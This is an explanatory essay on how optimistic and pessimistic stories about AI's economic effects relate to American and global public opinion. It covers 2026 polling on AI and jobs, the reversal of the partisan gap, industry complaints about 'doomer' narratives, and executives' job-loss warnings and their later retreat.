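# Optimistic and pessimistic stories about AI's economic effects, and how they shape public acceptance and policy

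## Economic stories about AI and what the public now believes

Economic stories about artificial intelligence (AI) are the accounts people repeat of what the technology will do to jobs, wages and prices. In optimistic stories, AI mainly brings growth, new jobs and cheaper goods. In pessimistic ones, it mainly brings job loss, lower pay and more concentrated wealth. Executives, economists, politicians and journalists tell both kinds, and they disagree about whether gloomy forecasts have turned the public against AI or people would feel much the same whatever anyone said. The answer matters for policy because legislators who regulate AI or fund retraining act on their expectations about its effects and answer to voters with expectations of their own.

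In June 2026, 52% of US adults told the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Interpreting these figures requires understanding three terms and how pollsters phrase their questions.

### Narratives, frames and salience

An economic narrative is a widely repeated story, true or false, about what is happening or will happen in the economy and why. One example is "AI will do the junior work, so firms will stop hiring graduates." It links a cause to a forecast, and people can repeat it in conversation without citing any numbers.

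A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some aspects and leaves out others. A headline about a new data centre can lead with construction jobs or the neighbours' electricity bills, and both headlines may be accurate.

Framing covers two different practices. In equivalency framing, a speaker words the same fact differently, as in "90% of the workforce has a job" and "10% of the workforce is unemployed", so any difference in people's reactions comes from the wording. In emphasis framing, a speaker chooses which facts to discuss. One might describe the new medicines AI may help to discover, and another the jobs it may remove. Their listeners receive different information, so they can react differently without being confused. Nearly all the argument over AI's economic stories concerns emphasis, which makes it harder to settle. Someone who turns against AI after hearing about layoffs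 may have been misled by a slanted account, or may simply have learned something. Experiments that give different texts to randomly chosen people can measure the change in opinion, but they cannot easily distinguish these two cases.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote. A nurse may sincerely tell a pollster that AI will destroy jobs and still vote based on the price of groceries. Poll questions about whether AI is good or bad do not measure salience, so a lopsided result is weak evidence about how many votes depend on the issue.

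### Five American surveys

Poll results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It found mixed evidence, with expectations leaning somewhat towards concern. By late 2026, expectations in the United States clearly lean that way, though how far is still open to dispute.

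The most careful comparison is Roser's (2026) *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data. It covers five surveys that used probability samples, meaning that the pollsters drew respondents at random from the whole population. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers, while Pew, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos used panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by mail. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give misleading results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% did.

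In all five surveys, negative answers outnumber positive ones. The margins vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from whether the pollster offered a middle answer.

Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.8 percentage points. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also offers an "equal" option between positive and negative; the figures below come from an earlier wave of the survey that Roser used. Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle option when they surveyed 3,270 adults on 4–11 May 2026, and only 9% chose the positive answer. The other two pollsters pushed people harder to take a side. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether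 people expect AI to do more harm or more good. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey, commissioned by ABC and the Washington Post, that asked whether AI is good or bad for society.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Positive | Negative | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 9% | 52% | 37% |
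| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 1,330 | 17% | 42% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 34% | 55% | none |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 42% | 57% | none |

The negative share ranges from 42% to 57%, and the positive share from 9% to 42%. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and a comparison with Pew suggests that this sent most ambivalent people to "good" and only a few to "bad". This is a rough inference, since feeling excited about AI is different from judging it good for society, and the surveys were months apart. Still, it suggests that Americans in the middle are less hostile to AI than Pew's headline ratio makes the country look. "More than five to one" and "57 to 42" are both correct summaries of American opinion in 2026, and a writer who cites only one of them is framing by emphasis.

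Strong opinions, however, are mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society, while 2% called it extremely good.

When Pew first asked in 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one, 37% to 18%. That year's question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so its results aren't perfectly comparable with later ones. Concern was 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The rise in concern was therefore mostly a single jump three years ago rather than a steady increase.

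The total has stayed flat, but the age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Young adults were the least worried group when Pew began asking, and now only people over 65 are more worried.

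### Growth without jobs

Answers about jobs are gloomier and getting worse. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expect more jobs, 10% expect little difference and 14% are not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among under-30s, from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac's polling shows an even faster shift, with the share expecting fewer job opportunities rising from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). General feeling about AI has barely shifted since 2023, but expectations about employment have clearly worsened, and a theory of why Americans dislike AI has to account for both.

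Wording matters here too. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs, and 18% said increase, more than three times Pew's share. CBS reported no "not sure" answer, set no 20-year horizon, and used YouGov's opt-in panel. Any of these could explain the gap. But 65% of the CBS sample still expected a decrease, and no plausible rewording would make that a minority.

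Americans are more optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth than on jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) presents the first monthly index by the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, based on online answers from more than 7,300 adults between 1 and 26 October. The index combines six items: quality of life, society, jobs, economic growth, support for AI development and support for new data centres. The overall score was 41.8 out of 100, on the negative side. Positive answers led only on growth, by 10 points, while negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether AI will create more jobs.

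Axios doesn't describe the CivicScience poll as a probability sample, so its exact levels deserve some caution. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), published by Fox News in April, reports a poll of voters that is a useful check. In that poll, 56% said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps, while 42% said it hurts the national economy and 27% said it helps. Fox's voters were thus negative about the economy as a whole, while CivicScience's respondents were mildly positive about growth, but both groups were far more negative about jobs than about the wider economy. That shared pattern is probably the most reliable finding in either poll, and it doesn't fit a simple division of the public into optimists and pessimists. Many Americans seem to accept the optimistic story about growth but doubt that the growth will bring them work.

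Some expect it to affect other people instead. In the Ipsos survey, 65% saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs and 54% saw a high risk that it will increase economic inequality, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier. YouGov (2026), polling its opt-in panel for the Economist in May, found young adults more likely than older adults both to believe that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone and to worry that it will replace jobs they depend on.

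People tend to be less pessimistic about AI's effects on themselves than on society. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% foresaw fewer job opportunities in general, but 30% feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Konduparty (2026), 53% worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work. In the October Ipsos survey, 50% called AI good for them personally and 49% called it bad, a much more favorable split than for society. People may base their view of the country on the news and their view of themselves on experience. They could equally expect the losses to fall on others first.

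Views on the pace of change are more uniform. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" in an October AP-NORC poll. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace about right, and 6% wanted it faster. In YouGov's May poll, 71% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% chose "too slowly". Pew surveyed 5,273 adults again on 12–18 October, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports growing worry that AI is moving too fast. The survey also found sharp rises, driven by young adults, in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and schooling. Jobs are a large part of American unease about AI, but that unease has grown recently partly because of other concerns.

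### The parties have changed places

From 2021 until June 2025, when the two parties drew level, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they felt more concerned than excited about AI. The gap closed because Republican concern fell 9 points after 2023, while Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025).

Monica Anderson and William Bishop of Pew reported in September that Democrats had overtaken Republicans as the more worried party in the June 2026 survey, both about AI in general and about its effect on jobs. Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited about AI in general. Around one in ten people in each party are enthusiastic.

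Seven points is a modest gap, and on some economic questions the parties are much further apart:

- On the pace of AI, YouGov found 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans saying "too fast", a difference of nine points.
- On job loss in the household, the Reuters/Ipsos figures were 61% and 47%.
- On a high risk of greater inequality, the October Ipsos survey had 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, a gap of thirty points.

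Yet majorities of both parties in that Ipsos survey saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs. They divide over whether the result will be unfair and over how serious AI's risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

The partisan gap in trust in government has also reversed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had more doubts than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Donald Trump, a Republican who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", has been president since January 2025. The timing is consistent with people judging AI partly by who is in charge of it, but also with partisans merely doubting whatever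 the other side's president praises. Regular polls cannot separate these explanations.

### Other countries

Americans' views of AI are not typical. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup poll published in September 2026. In 25 countries a majority of adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 a majority expected it to be good for their country. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. Dreksler and colleagues found the same division in older surveys, where people in China and India were often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain.

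Days before Gallup, Pew published its own survey of 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). In 34 of them, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it; Gallup's headline count was also 34, but pointed the other way. *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the median shares across countries, with 46% expecting fewer jobs, 9% more, 13% little difference and 25% unsure. The United States, at 71%, was the third most pessimistic, behind South Korea and Australia at 76% each. Nigerians were almost evenly split, with 27% expecting more jobs and 26% fewer.

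Some of the conflict between the two polls again comes from their different questions. Pew also asked its concerned-or-excited question abroad, with the middle answer included, and Israel was the only country where the excited outnumbered the concerned. On Gallup's positive-or-negative question, positive answers led nearly everywhere. People can feel good about AI, find it useful, expect it to eliminate jobs, and be more worried than excited about where it is going without contradicting themselves.

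People in poorer countries are much less likely to expect AI to cause job losses, and more of them are unsure. Within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated respondents are more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because fewer of them answer "not sure". People who have heard a lot about AI tend to be more worried about jobs than people who have heard little. Hearing about AI may not be the cause, since well-informed people also tend to hold the office jobs that AI seems most likely to affect. But the pattern gives little support to the hope that familiarity alone will make people optimistic about jobs.

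### Three readings of the polls

One view is that AI is unpopular in the West because its makers have never told a believable hopeful story about it. Whether that is right depends on whether a better story can change public opinion, and whether one ever did for an earlier technology. A second view is that people are right to expect job losses and that leaders should keep warning them. That depends on whether warnings lead governments to prepare or only frighten workers, employers and investors into causing the damage themselves. A third view is that people respond more to who gains from AI and who decides about it than to any message. The test is whether opinion follows what people hear or what happens to their pay, their towns and their say in decisions about AI.

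## The view that AI lacks a hopeful story

People who build and sell AI tend to blame its unpopularity on how people, themselves included, have talked about it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has pressed this point hardest. In January 2026 he told a podcast that one of his main lessons from the previous year was "the battle of narratives" between people who foresee doom and people who don't. He granted that dismissing either side entirely was "too simplistic", according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, but he thought well-respected people had done great harm with a "doomer narrative". Huang believes the critics are winning and, according to *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a New York Times article republished in The Star, accuses them of "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would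 improve it.

Much of Huang's anger concerns predictions of human extinction. In September he called them "irresponsible" and suspected the AI leaders who make them of "ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast in August that AI builders had spent years discussing extinction and disappearing jobs and had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports. In November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in an interview that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and that people are more likely to "index their minds on the negatives", according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*.

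Unlike Huang and Altman, William Quinn doesn't sell AI. A finance lecturer at Queen's University Belfast and co-author of *Boom and Bust*, a history of financial bubbles, he told the Times that he couldn't remember a boom that met "such active hostility". He said that electricity, bicycles and cars aroused hopes as well as fears, whereas AI is "notable, perhaps unique, for the lack of enthusiasm".

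This is a historian's hedged impression, and there are no polls of Victorian attitudes to bicycles to check it against. Even if Quinn is right that enthusiasm is lacking, he hasn't shown that a lack of good stories caused it. The Times article suggests a different cause, which is that the California gold rush and the dot-com boom gave ordinary people at least the illusion that they could join in, while most people encounter AI as something a company has added to their email.

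American wariness may also extend well beyond AI. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in an essay republished by Asia Times that Americans largely embraced the car, television, the computer and the internet, but he also lists recent movements against mRNA vaccines, electric cars, smartphones, and solar and wind power. If Americans have become warier of new technology in general, the failings of AI's publicists explain less of their wariness of AI.

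### From gloomy talk to late benefits

According to this view, people hear mostly about what AI will take away, so they expect to gain nothing themselves. They therefore resist it at work and fight data centres near their homes. Politicians respond by restricting the technology, and the medicines, cheaper services and new businesses it could bring arrive late or never. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, sets out most of this argument in a letter to readers, *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* (2025).

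People who say AI lacks a hopeful story argue that the public hears mostly about losses, largely by admitting their own industry's role. Ng blames "hype about AI's danger" and says much of it came from AI companies that wanted their technology to seem powerful. But supporters of this view don't measure what people hear, and the industry has also talked a good deal about the benefits. A Financial Times column, republished in The Irish Times as *AI has an awful image problem*, describes a mixed message in which executives promise "radical abundance" while also warning of lost jobs.

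There is good evidence that many people expect no personal gain from AI. The communications firm Edelman reported in January 2026 that two-thirds of low-income Americans in its survey thought "people like me will be left behind" by generative AI, and nearly half of high-income respondents agreed. But half of Americans told Ipsos in October that AI was good for them personally. Edelman's figures also don't show whether respondents' pessimism came from anything they had heard. A warehouse worker could reach the same conclusion from old payslips. Advocates of a better story mostly assume that the bad story led to the pessimism, and their whole case depends on that assumption.

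Ng cites Edelman's finding that 70% of Americans who rarely use AI give trust as a reason, while 55% give a lack of motivation or access. Even so, the Financial Times column reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population in the countries surveyed within three years, faster than earlier technologies.

Expecting job losses doesn't always make people hostile to AI either. Smith contrasts fearful Americans with relaxed South Koreans, but in Pew's 2026 survey South Koreans were more likely than Americans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

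The evidence on data centres is stronger. Ng says local protests in Indiana ended Google's plan for one there. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in a single quarter. Altman attributes this backlash to poor communication. But neighbours complain of noise, secrecy and the small number of jobs, and Ng concedes that their concerns go beyond a general dislike of AI. In Europe the main obstacle is the electricity grid, which a more hopeful story about AI would not fix. Denmark has about 60 gigawatts of projects waiting for a connection, compared with a peak demand of 7 gigawatts.

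Ng's claim that populist anger "raises the risk" of laws that hamper AI is modest and plausible. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI even if they slowed its development.

**Late benefits.** Those who hold this view give almost no argument for this step. It requires restrictions to delay useful applications at least as much as harmful ones, which depends on the law in question. A noise limit on a data centre, for example, is unlikely to delay a cancer drug. Huang's added claim that pessimism scares off investors looked weak when he made it, because Nvidia was then worth $4.5 trillion.

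Some of AI's own advocates think the benefits need to come first. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, said at Davos in January that AI must "do something useful" for people and communities, or it will lose "social permission" to use so much energy. Ng's first remedy is also to make sure that AI broadly benefits everyone. He notes that many people hear "higher productivity" as code for "my boss will make more money", or for layoffs. If acceptance follows benefits, as Nadella suggests, then a hopeful story can't do much to win it before the benefits arrive.

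### Hope as a guide to reform

A different version of the view comes from people who mainly criticise the AI industry. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, begin their essay *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, published on Schneier on Security, with a list of harms that includes deepfakes, exploited data labellers and the growing power of large technology companies. They fear that scientists, whom they see as best placed to steer AI, will consider it "a lost cause" and leave the steering to others. They cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which those more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life outnumbered the excited by nearly three to one.

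Schneier and Sanders use hope for a different purpose than Huang does. They want researchers to reform the industry, document harmful uses of AI, apply it to benefit the communities they serve, and prepare universities and democratic bodies for its effects. Researchers who took this advice might well create difficulties for AI companies. Schneier and Sanders praise projects that translate neglected languages or help policymakers take in the views of many constituents, because such projects give reformers something to aim for.

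They support the idea with a comparison to climate campaigning, where many people have argued that action requires a clear path to a good outcome. The psychologist and economist Per Espen Stoknes makes the fullest case in *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming*. He argues that constant messages about catastrophe lead people to guilt, denial and disengagement. People who are frightened and see nothing useful to do can still get rid of the fear by looking away. Researchers at Oxford found that more than 80% of climate news stories used a disaster frame.

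Research on health messages offers some support. In a 2012 meta-analysis, which pooled many earlier studies, Gallagher and Updegraff found that messages about the benefits of a healthy habit did more to get people to exercise, quit smoking or protect their skin than messages about the harm of neglecting it. The effect was small, though, and it appeared only in what people did, not in their attitudes or intentions, which are what polls about AI mostly measure. The messages also concerned choices people could make alone, whereas workers can't decide alone whether their employer will automate the accounts department.

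Another problem with the climate comparison is that many people who dislike AI are engaged. Residents have stopped data centres by organising and going to meetings. The industry's advocates fear that gloom makes people act, while Schneier and Sanders fear that it makes them give up. Both may be right about different people. People living near a proposed data centre can oppose its planning application, but a chemist who dislikes the whole industry has no such target.

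Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, offers a way to reconcile the two. Nat Kendall-Taylor heads the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues. He argues that two common ways of thinking about AI, as utopian progress or as unavoidable apocalypse, both suffer from "the curse of inevitability", because people who think AI will save or ruin everyone regardless see little reason to regulate it. He would instead remind the public that people make these products and that lawmakers can control them, as they control other industries.

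That agrees with the FrameWorks Institute's longer guide, *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, which advises moving away from stories of corporate interest and inevitable harm and towards stories of AI that people design for the public good. The institute developed its advice through interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Kendall-Taylor's stated goal is more demand for regulation, while Huang wants less regulation, so they could agree that the public needs more hope and still want opposite results.

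### The hopeful stories that already exist

One objection to this view is that hopeful accounts of AI are easy to find. The best known is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thought most people were underestimating "just how radical the upside of AI could be", and he described advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. He also wrote that fear was not enough of a motivator and that "we need hope as well" (quoted in EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*).

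Altman has written of "massive prosperity", and fiction has featured friendly machines for decades. Smith cites C-3PO, Commander Data and Wall-E, and thinks most AIs in science fiction are helpful.

Hopeful stories about AI already exist, so the complaint must be that they are vague, distant or unbelievable. Each of these criticisms has some merit.

Amodei's essay is vaguest about work, the subject that worries people most. He is fairly specific about disease, but he concedes that the present economic system may eventually stop making sense, and he leaves open what would replace it. Fifteen months later he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page sequel about the dangers. In it he recalls wanting to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which he says both the enthusiasts for faster AI and the advocates of safety had oddly failed to do. But the new essay is about a "turbulent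 and inevitable" passage, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world.

Distance is harder to fix because it comes partly from the economics. The gains from a new technology tend to be general while its pains are local, as the Financial Times column observes, and it is easier to name the jobs AI is disrupting today than to imagine those it will create. A programmer who loses a job knows when it happened, but nobody can yet name the people a future AI-designed drug will save.

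The same column reports that 73% of AI experts expect the technology to have a positive effect on people's jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Altman hasn't helped his own case. Free Press Journal notes that he said this year he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a feared jobs apocalypse, but elsewhere forecast that whole categories of jobs would disappear.

Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who has promoted the idea of technological abundance for years, asked his followers in August how the industry could regain trust. Although this audience already likes the hopeful story, the most popular reply told companies to prove their claims about abundance in health, housing, education and the cost of living, and added, "Not messaging. Not PR." Diamandis (2026) endorsed the reply in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*.

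### When abundance sounds like a threat

Some of the promises about AI may frighten people because they believe them. When the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, whether the world would still need humans, Gates replied, "Not for most things." That means leisure to someone who owns a large stake in a software company, but unemployment to someone who has rent due.

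Most adults get their share of what the economy produces through wages. In a story where machines do the work and goods become cheap, they lose that share and are assured instead that somebody will redistribute the gains. Amodei told the Financial Times that growth has been difficult in recent decades and redistribution relatively easy, and that AI may reverse this. If so, the hopeful story depends on redistribution, the harder of the two. The column proposes a radical shift of taxation from income to capital, which no government has yet attempted on that scale.

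A more attractive promise would be machines that raise pay and shorten the working week, but Perez (2026) points out in *AI was supposed to win people over by now* that the industry isn't offering this. People instead hear about possible job losses and AI features that they find much less compelling.

Altman seems to have noticed the problem. On the August podcast he mocked the industry's usual pitch as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts", and said companies should instead promise "more power and personal freedom", including a great boom in small businesses. This is a better story than a world without work because it gives people a role and something to own, but a payroll clerk would have to trade a salary for the risks of running a firm. Some commentators replied that the public was rejecting the bargain AI companies were asking it to accept, and that communication wasn't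 the main problem.

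## The view that warnings about lost jobs should be given

Dario Amodei, who wrote the best-known hopeful essay about AI, also gave the best-known warning about jobs. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

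Axios described how Amodei and others feared the job losses would happen. AI companies keep improving their models, the government keeps quiet for fear of alarming workers or losing ground to China, and most people pay no attention. Then, almost overnight, employers see how much they could save with AI and stop filling vacancies, and the public notices too late. Amodei said, "The first step is warn."

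He also argued that people who make a technology have a duty to be honest about its effects. That duty holds even if nobody prepares for job losses, since a student choosing a degree would still want to know what the builders expect. It also requires an executive who expects few job losses to say so.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that he had warned people so that policymakers and companies would have "the best chance to adapt and respond", and he denied being a "prophet of doom". Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can change from a toy into something that reshapes the economy.

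A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay shows what governments might do with the extra time. It proposes investment accounts that would give every American a stake in economic growth. The accounts have to start before job losses are visible because they take years to grow. Many states also run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that couldn't keep up during the pandemic, and states can't replace those systems during a crisis.

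The evidence for other proposals is weaker. Wage insurance tops up the income of laid-off workers who take lower-paid jobs. Anthropic cites encouraging results for it from the United States and less encouraging ones from Canada and Germany. Lawmakers who took the warning seriously would have time to prepare, but they couldn't be sure which preparations work.

### Why a warning that is probably wrong can be worth giving

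A self-defeating prediction is a forecast that helps prevent what it predicts, because people act on it. If a town hears that a flood is coming and raises its riverbanks, the streets stay dry, and a visitor might conclude that the forecaster was wrong.

A warning about lost jobs can be worth giving even if the losses would probably not have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a one-in-ten chance of AI causing mass unemployment, and that preparing for it costs $20 billion and would reduce the damage by $300 billion. On average, preparing saves a tenth of $300 billion, or $30 billion, which is $10 billion more than it costs. Nine times out of ten the disaster never comes and the money looks wasted, but preparing is still the right decision as long as the chance of mass unemployment is above about 7% ($20 billion divided by $300 billion).

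The case for warnings is weaker if lawmakers often ignore them and if the warnings themselves do harm. If lawmakers act on only half of them, the average gain from each warning falls to $5 billion, but every warning still frightens people. If that fear leads students to abandon useful courses or employers to freeze hiring, and this costs more than $5 billion per warning, the warnings do more harm than good. Their defenders therefore need to show that governments listen and that the public doesn't panic, as well as that the disaster is possible.

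Forecasters can also use the idea of a self-defeating prediction as an excuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. One way to test that claim is to see whether anyone prepared. In June 2026 Amodei thought that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress, and most of Anthropic's measures were still only proposals. So the government's response to his warning can't be the main reason American unemployment has stayed low.

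### How executives changed their tone

In 2025 several other executives gave warnings like Amodei's. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that many jobs would disappear entirely, and Jim Farley, chief executive of Ford, predicted that AI would replace almost half of American white-collar workers, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months, according to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026).

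Amodei was more optimistic on 5 May 2026, at an event in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the event.

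Amodei was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, AI could make legal advice so cheap that many more people buy it, keeping lawyers busy. But if each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, clients must bring ten times as many for law firms to need the same number of lawyers. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

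Three weeks later Altman told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He defended having raised the subject, because the risk had seemed real and might still be. Suleyman retreated in June, saying he expected AI to help office workers with their tasks rather than replace them.

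Anthropic joined the retreat from job-loss warnings only briefly. Amodei changed his emphasis for about a month but never withdrew his forecast of 10–20% unemployment. In the same week as Altman's speech, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports. In his June essay Amodei wrote of "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss whatever anyone did. He also repeated the unemployment forecast to ABC News, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

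Chief executives in other industries also seem less worried about job losses, though the evidence usually cited for this is weaker than it looks. ifeng's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the share expecting AI investment to bring large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. The figures come from the consultancy EY-Parthenon, which surveys 1,200 chief executives in 21 countries each quarter.

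The two figures come from different questions. EY's *CEOs double down on AI, transformation and M&A to drive growth* (2026) reports that 46% expected AI investment to reduce headcount, with no mention of large cuts, and that the share had fallen to 24% by December 2025. In the spring survey, EY-Parthenon's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), the 20% had chosen "Reducing hiring in certain roles" from a list that allowed at most two answers. Someone who expected to hire fewer people but cared more about retraining might not have chosen it.

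The fall from 46% to 24% is probably real, and it came before the AI executives softened their message. But in Oliver Wyman Forum's survey *The CEO Agenda 2026*, the share of chief executives cutting junior roles, the jobs Amodei was most worried about, was twice as high as in 2025.

### Evidence, backlash or share sales

The executives say they changed their minds because of the facts. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Journal that they may have noticed the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected. The payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs also found that employment grew about 10% faster at the companies spending most on AI than at similar companies that hadn't adopted it. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that is already growing has more money to spend on AI.

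Autor also suggested a commercial motive. Tech Brew quotes him as saying it was "simply bad business" to tell people that your product will destroy the economy. Polls showed growing hostility to AI, and companies that needed permission to build data centres had good reason to sound less threatening.

Two of the companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to file confidentially within weeks and might seek a valuation of $1 trillion. Wallstreetcn reported that Anthropic had also filed confidentially. It quoted the AI consultant Bob Hutchins as saying that companies can't win over bankers and small investors with talk of mass unemployment.

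The share sales don't explain why Amodei returned to his gloomiest forecast in June, since Anthropic had the same reason as OpenAI to sound cheerful. They also can't explain why chief executives in retail or mining, who were not taking an AI company public, became less likely to expect job cuts during 2025.

New evidence probably explains most of the wider change of mind. Commercial pressure may explain why AI executives announced their changes of mind so publicly and within a few weeks of each other. Altman's case is the hardest to judge, because both the evidence and his company's interests gave him reason to change his mind.

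### What has happened to jobs so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring was weak that month, but unemployment was still less than half the low end of Amodei's range.

His own company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July. Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks are often automated with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that McCrory also didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

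Raising unemployment from 4% to 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast, would put roughly 10 million more Americans out of work. Wallstreetcn cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from mid-2026 that AI had been removing about 16,000 jobs a month, after counting the jobs it created. At that rate, it would remove about 700,000 more by May 2030, when Amodei's five years end. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but AI would have to remove jobs about fifteen times faster for unemployment to reach even 10%.

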